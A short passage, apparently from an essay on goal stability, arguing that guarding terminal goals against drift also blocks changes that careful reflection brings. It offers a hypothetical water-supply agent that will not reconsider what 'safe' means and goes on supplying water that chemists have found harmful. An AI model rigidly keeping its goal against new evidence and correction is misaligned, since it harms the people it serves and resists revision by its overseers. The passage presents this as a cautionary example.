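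Changes in terminal goals are harder to judge because there may be no deeper goal to measure them against. Finnveden and colleagues note that their precautions would block changes that come from careful reflection as well as unwanted drift. An institution that feared any change could even ban philosophical inquiry, which might keep its values stable even if they made no sense. A water agent that refused to reconsider what "safe" means could keep its goal unchanged for fifty years and still supply water that chemists had found to be harmful.
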